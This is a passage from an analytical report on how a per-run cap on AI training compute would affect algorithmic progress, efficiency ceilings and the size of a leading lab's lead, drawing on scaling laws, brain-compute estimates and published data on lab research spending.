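A limit on compute could also keep researchers from finding methods that look useless in small experiments and pay off only in large ones. Tom Davidson, who helped develop the measurement of compute-equivalent gains, doubts that this is a serious obstacle. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few labs can do frontier runs. Josephson replies that experiments now considered small may be large enough to reveal these methods. An experiment on a few hundred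 modern chips is small compared with a frontier run, but still far beyond what an independent researcher can afford.

Under a cap, the argument applies to fewer methods. A method that helps only in runs above the cap is of no use to a lab that obeys it. The argument still applies to methods that start to help somewhat below the cap, because a lab with spare chips for experiments of that size is better placed to find them.

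### Old and new recipes at the same budget

To approximate progress under a cap, one can give methods from different years the same compute. Patel and Han did this for 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), a Dwarkesh Podcast article. For each year they chose a published training recipe, from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model from 2025, and a public collection of training text. They trained combinations of recipes and datasets at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, adjusting the balance between parameter count and amount of text each time. They scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks rather than by loss, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text.

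At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, or 1.51 times a year. Switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to 3.7 times as much, or 1.24 times a year. Switching both together, from the 2019 text and recipe to those of 2025, gave an improvement of 1.57 times a year (1.49 to 1.65 at one standard deviation).

A gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains from recipes and data would give 44 times. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of progress as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add in benchmark points multiply in compute only if each doubling of compute raises the score equally for every combination of recipe and data. The joint figure of about 15 is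 therefore the right one for progress at a fixed budget. Its shortfall from the product of the separate gains resembles the one Gundlach and colleagues found among components.

A 15-fold gain in six years is well below the usual estimate of threefold a year, which would give more than 700-fold. Patel and Han offer several reasons for the difference. Their runs were too small to show many scale-dependent gains, they chose one recipe and one collection per year without establishing that these were the best, and a coding benchmark would have favored different data. They also held the tokenizer fixed. Some individual results are odd. The Pile, a large and varied collection, did worse than the much smaller 2019 collection, perhaps because its patents and legal opinions help little with general questions.

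Their experiment also provides little evidence about post-training, which they credit with much of the progress of the past two years. The split between gains from data and gains from recipes may also change with scale. Careful filtering helps small models, which can absorb little, while large models need far more text and can make use of poorer text. Many recipe changes keep very large runs from breaking down but show no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Under a cap, labs would no longer need new methods to keep ever larger runs stable, so some current research would become unnecessary.

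Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, makes a cruder comparison using nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes, who stresses that he is no expert in training language models, guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better use of the hardware 2.5, better learning algorithms 5 and better data 8. If he is right, the last two cut the FLOP needed about 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, which is close to what Patel and Han measured.

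| Estimate | Size of run (FLOP) | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing runs | Up to 1.3 × 10²² | 2012–2023 | 3,360× | 2.1× |
| The same, small runs | 10¹⁶ | 2012–2023 | About 20× | 1.3× |
| Their earlier version, growing runs | Up to the 2025 frontier | 2017–2025 | 21,400× | 3.5× |
| Their earlier version, fixed runs | 10¹⁸ | 2017–2025 | 155× | 1.9× |
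| Patel and Han | 10¹⁹ | 2019–2025 | About 15× | 1.57× |

The figures from the earlier version are less encouraging about progress under a compute cap than they look, because they begin with the switch to transformers. That switch accounts for most of the 155 and can't happen again. Patel and Han start after the switch. None of the three fixed budgets in the table is within five orders of magnitude of a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP.

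### When experiments grow but runs do not

A per-run cap would not stop labs from adding chips for research, and the experiments above hold only the training run fixed. Whitfill and colleagues have a model that treats the two kinds of compute separately. In their model, the length of task that an AI agent can complete depends on training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A, and A improves as labs spend experiment compute E:

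dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ determines how much extra experiment compute speeds up research, and a larger β means that improvements become harder to find as A rises. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E. The growth of task length Y is then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E),

where γ is the percentage increase in task length from 1% more effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that C and E rise in step with a lab's total research compute. Capability growth is then proportional to compute growth, and halving one halves the other.

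A per-run cap stops growth in training compute (C), but experiment compute (E) can still grow. One estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. At that value, if E kept growing at its old rate, capability growth would fall to 0.95/1.95, or about half its former pace. If E also stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but in proportion to t^(1/β), so the annual percentage gain would shrink towards zero.

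This result assumes that experiment compute is the only input to research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add staff, which get about two-thirds of the weight in the estimate for OpenAI. OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, capability under a cap would grow at about a third of the uncapped rate on these figures, because staff have been growing more slowly than chips. Treating experiment compute as the only input also rules out the possibility that AI systems do enough research to make up for scarce compute.

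They found that task length rose fairly steadily with training compute within two families of AI models, over about four orders of magnitude. This supports the part of their theoretical model that involves γ, but it doesn't test the equation for research. Their model also gives A the same value at every size of run. If much of the past rise in A came from applying scale-dependent methods in larger runs, as the MIT experiments suggest, the share of progress that continues under a cap would be smaller than a half or a third.

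### A size of run that nobody has searched for long

Most of this evidence suggests that progress would be slower under a cap on training compute. Forethought accepts this inference but also gives a reason to doubt it. In the earlier MIT figures, efficiency doubled about every 7 months while runs grew and about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. If past trends hold, progress under a cap would be roughly half as fast as it was while runs grew, and slower still without another change as large as the transformer.

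But if methods depend on scale, past progress may be a poor guide. Forethought imagines a separate pool of possible improvements for each size of run. A pool opens when labs can afford runs of that size, and researchers gradually exhaust it. If all improvements were scale-independent, there would be a single pool, and the past rate of discovery would help predict the future rate. With many pools, discoveries at 10¹⁸ FLOP are little evidence of how much there is to find at 10²⁷. A method that multiplies efficiency by 3 at today's scale might multiply it by 100 at a larger one. Efficiency at a fixed but very large budget could therefore improve faster than it ever did at a small one.

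The relative weight of the two inferences depends on the level of the cap. A cap well below the frontier would hold labs at a size where researchers have already spent years looking for improvements, so the slow rates measured in small runs seem a reasonable guide there. A cap at or near the frontier would stop growth just as labs were beginning to search a new pool of improvements, so the early years under it could be productive. Even then, the pool would not refill, because that depends on larger runs.

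Forethought concludes that if most past improvements were scale-dependent, a hard limit on run size would hold back capabilities for longer than earlier estimates implied, and governments would have less need to restrict algorithmic research too. It also expects that holding back algorithmic progress while runs keep growing would be harder, because larger runs make good methods more obvious. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so a lab that had missed the design would soon notice it.

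Post-training is the largest unknown. Forethought thinks it fairly likely that gains from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, also depend on scale. A model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving much sooner than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured how gains vary with compute in pre-training, but no one has done the same for this method. If Forethought is right, a model trained under a low compute cap would gain less from it than today's largest models do, however much post-training compute the rules allowed.

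## How efficient training can become, and what a lead is worth near the limit

Efficiency gains can't continue forever at any fixed training budget. If there is a most efficient way to train a model, the leading lab can't surpass it, and a follower that keeps improving will eventually reach it. How soon this matters depends on how far today's methods are from the limit. Mathematicians have proved little about that distance, so most estimates start from the human brain, which learns a great deal with modest computation.

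### Limits from mathematics, physics and fitted curves

Learning theory gives lower bounds on the number of examples a learner needs. In the standard setting, the learner has to find the right rule within a known class of rules. The VC dimension, d, measures how rich the class is by the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. To guarantee an error rate below ε, a learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d/ε, so halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number.

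The guarantee has to hold for the hardest rule in the class and the hardest selection of examples. A language model is trained on one selection, human text, which is full of regularities. The bound also applies only to the chosen class, and a lab can switch to a class that suits text better, as the field did when it moved to transformers.

Proofs about the number of operations needed are weaker still. For problems whose answers are easy to check, the best proven lower bounds on general logic circuits are only a few operations per bit of input, little more than it takes to read the data. Worst-case results can also mislead. Finding the best settings for a neural network with just three units is NP-complete, so no one knows a method that is fast in every case, yet developers routinely train networks with billions of parameters. The hard limits that people can name are far from current practice.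 For example, Davidson and Houlden (2025) observe in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that nobody could train a human-level system with the compute of a single pass through GPT-4.

Physical limits on the energy per operation don't determine how many operations learning takes. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips at that limit could do about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. The chips in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then use less than a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, compared with about 280,000 now. Many more followers could afford a cap-sized run, and every lab could afford more experiments, but the cap would still allow the same number of operations in each run.

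Scaling laws contain a floor, the loss that training can't remove. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts it at 1.9, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 1.7. The floor reflects how unpredictable text is, so it limits how well any model can predict the next token, but not how little compute a model needs to get close to that limit. The compute needed depends on the scaling law's exponent and multiplier, which describe particular methods. The switch from LSTMs to transformers raised the exponent, and a future design might raise it again.

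### The brain as an existence proof

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, draws on consultations with more than 30 experts and considers four ways of estimating the brain's computing power. It concludes that, more likely than not, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. The uncertainty is large, and its estimates from the brain's signalling mechanisms run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

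Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person who has been learning for thirty years has used about 10²⁴ FLOP, or between 10²² and 10²⁶ on the wider range. The 6ND rule gives a similar answer if each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, counts as a parameter and each second of life as a token: 6 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Even the strictest prohibitions among the treaty proposals begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, which on the central estimate is about as much computation as a person uses to grow up and learn a profession.

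People also learn from far less data than frontier models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many.

Patel argues that models would still learn less from each token than people do even if they had as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Larger models learn more from each token, but in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the losses from limited model size and limited text are separate terms, and even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much text to reach the same loss. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. If so, far better methods of learning are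 possible, but we can't infer from this how long they would take to find.

The figure of 10²⁴ leaves out the computation evolution used to shape the brain before any of this learning began. Patel replies that the human genome is about three gigabytes, too small to hold a frontier model's trained parameters, which take up terabytes. He thinks evolution found good settings and learning objectives, while the equivalent of training happens within a lifetime. A lab would still have to find its own version of those settings. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) describes a small-scale parallel, in which networks already trained at length on related tasks learned new ones from few examples, but only within a narrow domain. Under a per-run cap, this kind of search might count as experiments, which the cap doesn't limit, and a lab with many chips could do more of it.

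Others say the comparison leaves out much of what people learn from. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that teenagers learn to drive in thirty hours only after about two decades of general learning. Patel answers that even with those years included, teenagers have seen a thousand to ten thousand times less data than self-driving cars needed. Counting everything the senses take in would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But, as *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also notes, people who are blind or deaf receive much less of this and have normal general intelligence. According to the same essay, children's choice of what to explore could in theory account for the whole difference, but the choices they actually make don't look very efficient.

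The tasks differ as well. A frontier model learns dozens of languages, several branches of law and most programming tools, while a person learns a small part of this, so some of the extra data and compute goes toward breadth. Carlsmith's figure is for the compute needed to perform tasks, not to learn them, and it assumes the right software, which may be very hard to write. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* instead measures the brain by how much its cells communicate, and the paper's estimates span a factor of about 35. The human example is therefore good evidence that training can become much more efficient, but poor evidence of how much more efficient.

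### Estimating the room that remains

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much less efficient AI training is than human learning. They suppose that training a hypothetical AI system that could replace all the researchers at an AI company would take 10²⁸ FLOP, and they assume that each of the system's operations is as useful as one in a human expert's brain. Since the expert needed only 10²⁴ FLOP to learn, the system's training is 10,000 times less efficient, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They widen this to between two and six orders of magnitude to allow for uncertainty about the brain and the training run.

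They then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. The largest inefficiency they identify is that the brain gets too little data for its size. By the 2022 ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a system with 10¹⁴ connections should see two million times more data than a person does. A naive extrapolation of that scaling law suggests that a better balance of size and data would cut compute by a factor of about 30,000. People also spend only part of their time learning things relevant to their work, and much of the teaching they receive is poor.

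The brain's design also has limits. Its signals travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts to nearby activity, whereas computer training can adjust every parameter at once. The genome limits how complicated the brain's learning procedure can be, and people have to coordinate through language. Combining the traits behind exceptional human ability might add the equivalent of 100 IQ points.

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
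|---|---|
| Enough data for the brain's size | 10–100,000× |
| More relevant data | 3–10× |
| Better data | 3–300× |
| Escape from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the best human variation | 3–10× |
| Better learning procedures | 3–30× |
| Better coordination between copies | 3–10× |

The low ends multiply to about 7,000 and the high ends to almost 10¹⁴, or roughly 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10 orders of magnitude because 14 seemed extreme and some items may overlap. Adding the first gap gives a total of 6 to 16. Forethought's earlier note applies the same method to a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, Forethought's guess at the time for the size of GPT-6, and gets 9 to 15.

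Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that most of these factors are guesses. The largest relies on the same scaling law that Patel uses to argue that people learn in some other way, and if he is right, the law is a poor guide to what the brain would gain from more data. The last item concerns how well many copies work together, which is not a property of a single training run. The gains would also be much larger than any on record. The fastest gain that Davidson and Houlden cite is a factor of 100 in three years, for matching GPT-2.

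Davidson and Houlden's figure describes the room to improve capability while training compute stays fixed, as it would for a lab at the cap. They think there may be much less room to reduce the compute needed for a given capability, because very small training runs hit hard limits. A low enough cap might therefore keep some capabilities permanently out of reach, though nobody knows how low it would have to be.

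Davidson and Houlden convert 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains into 6 to 16 years of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Part of that growth came from increasing the size of training runs, which a cap would stop. If efficiency tripled each year, the same gains would take 13 to 34 years. At the 1.57-fold yearly rate that Patel and Han measured in small runs, they would take 31 to 82. These estimates ignore any speed-up from AI systems that do research, which is the main subject of Davidson and Houlden's model.

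Under the same assumptions, a lab capped at 10²⁵ FLOP would need methods a thousand times more efficient than those used in the 10²⁸ FLOP run to train the hypothetical AI researcher. Developing them would take about six years at the threefold rate and fifteen at the slower one, if the improvements worked at the smaller size. The lab's methods would still be about ten times less efficient than human learning.

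### What a ceiling does to a lead

Call the highest efficiency that any lab can reach A_max. Then

A(leader) / A(follower) ≤ A_max / A(follower).

The leader's efficiency advantage can't exceed the follower's remaining room for improvement. If the follower is within a factor of three of the ceiling on training efficiency, the leader is at most three times as efficient, however many chips and researchers it has. As the follower approaches the ceiling, the ratio of the two labs' efficiencies must approach one. This assumes that the follower keeps improving and that both labs have the same ceiling, though the ceilings may differ if one lab has better private data.

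A distant limit on efficiency has little effect on the lead. If the follower can still improve by six orders of magnitude, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, the inequality allows up to a millionfold lead. After ten years, it would still allow a 17-fold lead if the follower improved threefold a year, and an 11,000-fold lead if it improved 1.57-fold a year. These are upper bounds, not predictions. Over such a period, the lead depends on how quickly each lab finds improvements and how quickly those improvements spread.

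Near the ceiling, a follower can be years behind and still have models that are almost as good. If the leader is 1.2 times as efficient as the follower and efficiency grows by only 5% a year, the follower is almost four years behind, but the difference between their models may be too small for most users to notice.

### Converting an efficiency lead into capability

To see how different the models would be, write loss in terms of effective compute E:

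L = L₀ + a × E^(−α).

If the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, its reducible loss, the part above the floor, is R^(−α) times the follower's. The exponent α was 0.093 in the MIT team's experiments with small transformers and 0.155 in the scaling law that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use.

| Efficiency lead | Cut in reducible loss, α = 0.093 | Cut in reducible loss, α = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
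| 2× | 6% | 10% |
| 3× | 10% | 16% |
| 10× | 19% | 30% |
| 100× | 35% | 51% |

The 30% cut applies only to the reducible loss, which is a small part of the total. In the formula from *Meek Models*, the reducible loss at an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP is 0.14 and the total is 1.84, so a tenfold lead lowers the total by only 2%, to 1.80. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that, for the largest models, another tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions.

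The same tenfold lead in compute looks more valuable on the capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks. Capability on that scale rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so the lead is worth about 0.39 units. That is roughly eight months of past progress at the frontier, where the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The lowest and highest slopes from the three Meta families give a range of six to ten months.

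### Whether the models converge

*Meek Models* makes the case that such leads eventually stop mattering. Gundlach and colleagues compare a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better methods (2.8 a year). The frontier developer's advantage in effective compute grows without limit. The gap in loss grows too at first, but then shrinks, because both models approach the same floor. The gap is largest at

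t = ln[ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_a)] / (α × ln g_i),

where t is the number of years since the meek budget was enough for a frontier model, and g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, methods and investment. Their numbers put the peak at 3.3 years, when the gap in loss is about 0.20. After ten years it is about 0.09 and after twenty about 0.01. With α at 0.093, the peak comes at 5.6 years.

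Under a cap, the follower would be better placed than the meek developer, because the leader's runs could not keep growing. If the leader stayed ten times as efficient while shared methods improved, its reducible loss would stay 30% below the follower's, but the absolute gap would shrink as both losses fell. That gap would halve about every four years at threefold annual progress and about every ten years at the 1.57-fold rate.

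The evidence that real models follow this pattern is thin. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had caught up remarkably with the best models on MMLU-Pro. But a cheap model can come from a lab with a very large training budget, so this is weak evidence about poorer developers. When they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap appeared constant or growing. They also calculated how many tokens an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts text better. At a 5% error rate, it is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. For the tenfold lead above, where the gap is 0.043, that is about 60 tokens, or a few sentences. The models would therefore still differ, although a human reader would need many more tokens to tell.

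Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their argument concerns prediction of a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which change what a model learns from. Even for text, a large gain in ability can lower average loss only slightly. For example, only a small share of tokens involve elementary arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules to predict them well.

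Whether the performance gap between the frontier developer and its competitors closes depends on how performance is measured. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that even if the frontier developer's compute keeps growing exponentially faster than its competitors', the gap closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure without one, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The length of task that a model can complete doesn't meet that condition.

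Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that the model fails if it gets any of them wrong, and that each step has an independent error rate of ε. The longest task that the model completes with probability q has about

n ≈ −ln(q)/ε

steps. If the error rate per step falls in proportion to the reducible loss, a tenfold lead at α = 0.155 reduces it by 30%. Say the follower's model errs on 0.1% of steps and the leader's on 0.07%. On tasks of 10 steps they succeed 99.0% and 99.3% of the time. On tasks of 1,000 steps the rates are 37% and 50%, and on tasks of 5,000 steps, 0.7% and 3%. Compute is an expensive way to get the same advantage, since Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much. With α at 0.093, it would take about 1,700 times as much.

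In practice, models can notice and correct mistakes, and errors in consecutive steps are not independent. The formula also seems to understate the value of effective compute, since it implies that tenfold growth in a year should lengthen the tasks models can complete by only about 40%. The research organisation METR reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that task lengths had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If effective compute did grow about tenfold a year, a tenfold lead might mean tasks three times as long, though some of the growth in task length may come from post-training and other changes that the formula leaves out.

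Fogelson and colleagues assume that effective compute can grow without end, so a cap changes their long-run result. If every lab trains at a cap of C and efficiency has a ceiling of A_max, effective compute can never exceed A_max × C. Any measure that depends only on effective compute, even task length, then has an upper limit too, and the gap between leader and follower closes as the follower approaches the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this could take decades without help from AI systems that do research.

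Until then, the value of a lead depends on the use. An ordinary phone can now run a chess program that beats the world champion, so a better program adds little for anyone who wants to beat human players. In a match between programs, the stronger one still has the advantage. Some dangerous capabilities resemble the first case, because once a model can reliably guide a novice through a hazardous procedure, further improvement may matter much less than the fact that many developers can train one. Attack and defence in computer networks may be closer to the second, because each side's success depends on how good the other is. Where a government gives a contract to the developer whose model scores highest, a small lead is enough to win the whole contract.

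## What experiments below the cap give a lab with more chips

How far a leading lab gets ahead under a cap depends partly on how many ideas it can test. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a model will help, so they train models with and without the change and compare them. A per-run cap doesn't limit how many of these trials a lab can run.

### Where research compute goes

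The simplest comparison is an ablation of a single component, which means training a model with and without it. One pair of runs seldom shows whether the component helps, because a new component often needs different hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each error. With the wrong settings, a good idea can look bad. Researchers also have to test at several sizes because gains can depend on scale. If a lab trains a model with and without a change at 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the cap, the six runs use about 22% as much compute as one cap-sized run, and every extra combination of settings uses more. Some runs also crash or produce models too poor to be informative.

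Kyutai, a Paris research lab, logged the 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses those logs to break down where the compute went. Designing and tuning the model took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and ablations and safety analyses 11%. The final versions took less than 4%. Novelty made a large difference. Kyutai used about 6.5 times the compute of the final run on the fairly standard text model that Moshi builds on, and about 40 times on the main speech model, which had few precedents.

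The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, a family of open language models, is closer to what commercial labs build. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that development took 6.85 million of 8.34 million chip-hours (82.2%), excluding synthetic data generation. Development took 68.5% of the compute in pre-training and more than 91% in every stage of post-training. Morrison and colleagues put the share at about 50% for an earlier family of models and attribute the rise to the added stages, each with its own settings to search. According to the abstract of the earlier paper, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), development had about half the impact of training, which would make its earlier share only a third of the total and the rise larger.

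Commercial labs don't publish such logs, but Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

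Zhipu and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI total is less certain because Epoch AI estimated it from press reports about investor documents, and assumed that a $1 billion research bill, which OpenAI was spreading over several years, was half of the true cost. The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, and falls to 12.2% without that model's family.

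These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Some of the remainder also went to things other than experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the composition of experiment compute as unclear and asks labs to publish it. Even so, three companies of very different sizes and a non-profit institute all spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs.

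A cap would therefore free little compute for experiments. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run in 2024, its other research compute would have grown by only about a tenth. A cap does, however, change the size of the models that the experiments are meant to improve.

### How much compute a published discovery took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models: Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used to train all the models in the original paper and noted how powerful the researchers' hardware was.

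Nine of the innovations took negligible compute, mostly because they do the same calculation faster and a short test is enough to check them. Among the other 27, the compute used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the computing power of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips.

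Barnett then counted how many innovations a limit would have ruled out. Limiting compute to the amount used to train GPT-2, somewhat over 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting hardware to eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His FLOP limit covers all the experiments behind a paper, so it is much stricter than a per-run cap. Of the 36, the one that used the most compute trains a model to predict several tokens at once, and its paper used 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP in total. A per-run cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest in the treaty proposals, would therefore not have blocked any experiment on the list.

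But the half of the innovations that fit under the GPT-2 limit are mostly the older ones. Eight of the innovations date from 2024, and each used at least 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than GPT-2 did. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation among those needing non-negligible compute would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks that limits at those levels might slow progress. The projection may not hold under a per-run cap. Experiments have grown partly because final runs have, and researchers working on models of a fixed size would have less reason to keep enlarging their tests.

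Barnett's counts also leave out a good deal of compute. Papers report the experiments that worked, and the Moshi logs give a rough idea of how much that omits. Ablations and final runs together used about 15% of Moshi's compute, so the total was nearly seven times what those runs used. Barnett counted only the paper that introduced each method, although labs often use far more compute checking that it still works at scale. He had no data on the closed labs, which probably run the largest experiments, and he left out post-training. On the other hand, his counts could overstate the compute needed, because he reports what researchers used and they had no strong reason to economise.

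### How many cap-sized runs a lab can do

Take a chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, and suppose that training makes use of 40% of it. The number of cap-sized runs a lab can do in a year is

runs per year = chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.16 × 10⁷ / cap,

where 3.16 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. The table compares a leader that has 100,000 chips for research with a follower that has 2,000.

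| Cap (FLOP) | Leader: time per run | Leader: runs per year | Follower: time per run | Follower: runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 1,260 | 14 days | 25 |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 126 | 5 months | 2.5 |
| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 13 | 4 years | 0.25 |

The 40% is generous, since Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training, but a lower figure would reduce both labs' runs by the same proportion. The two fleets are rather modest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute that year went to research and training. With half of that fleet, OpenAI could do about 11,000 runs a year at 10²⁴ FLOP or 110 at 10²⁶. MiniMax's $141 million would rent about 8,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour, enough for 100 runs at the lower cap or one at the higher.

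No lab would spread a 10²⁴ run over 100,000 chips, because coordinating so many on so small a job wastes much of their time. The leader would more likely do fifty runs side by side, each on 2,000 chips for two weeks. It would still finish about 1,260 runs a year, but it couldn't use the results of one run to design another that overlaps with it. Both labs would get about 25 rounds of trial and correction in the year, with fifty runs per round for the leader and one for the follower.

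The level of the cap therefore determines what kind of advantage the leader has. At 10²⁴ FLOP, both labs can test ideas at full size, but the leader can test more of them. At 10²⁶, the follower can't finish a single full-size run in a year, so it has to guess how results from smaller experiments will carry over, while the leader can check with a full-size run. This is a particular handicap for the follower with methods that help only in large runs.

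Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a similar ratio. They measure the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford as

E = x × (research compute) / (training compute),

where x is the benefit of learning from smaller tests. If results from runs a thousand times smaller carry over reliably, x is 1,000. While frontier runs keep growing, a lab that doubles its research chips may gain no full-size experiments at all, because each experiment has doubled in size too. Under a per-run cap the denominator stops growing, and every additional chip adds to the count, for the follower as well as the leader.

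### Choosing the best of many runs

One way to put a value on extra trials is to treat them as a lottery. Suppose that the runs of a given lab vary in efficiency for reasons nobody can predict, and that the lab keeps the best. If the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, the best of 25 runs will on average be 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.24 above it. The leader's expected advantage is then about

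R = 10^(σ × (3.24 − 1.97)),

where σ is the standard deviation in factors of ten.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* provides a starting estimate of σ. It found that models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th, after accounting for developer and release period. On a bell curve, those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so σ is log₁₀(41)/2.56, or 0.63, and R is about 6.

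| σ (factors of ten) | Cap of 10²⁴: best of 1,000 runs against best of 25 | Cap of 10²⁶: best of 13 runs against a single run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 6.4× | 11× |
| 0.3 | 2.4× | 3.2× |
| 0.1 | 1.3× | 1.5× |

The right-hand column overstates how well the follower does, because the follower would need four years to finish its single run. The leader still gains more from its trials at the higher cap, because going from one run to 13 raises the expected best result by more than going from 25 to 1,000. If algorithms improve threefold per year, a sixfold lead equals about 20 months of progress, and the 1.3-fold lead in the bottom row equals about three months.

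The top row is an upper bound on the gain from luck and selection, and the real gain is probably much smaller. With σ at 0.63, the best of 1,000 runs would be about 110 times as efficient as an ordinary run from the same lab. A lab could then match more than four years of progress at the threefold annual rate just by repeating runs and keeping the best one, and no lab reports such a gain.

Much of the 41-fold spread must come from something other than the luck of individual runs. The compute figures contain errors because many developers don't disclose how much text they used. The study also divided two and a half years into only three periods, so part of the spread comes from newer models being better than older ones. Some models were also built to be good at the kind of question in the test. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread rises to 186-fold, and the study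 suggests that some developers may have focused on mathematics. A lab that has found a good recipe would also keep using it, so its next thousand runs would resemble each other far more than models released years apart for different purposes.

Choosing the best run is itself difficult because test scores are noisy, and the run with the highest score out of 1,000 is often one that got lucky on the test. The calculation also assumes that the leader spends its whole fleet on full-size runs, leaving nothing for smaller experiments.

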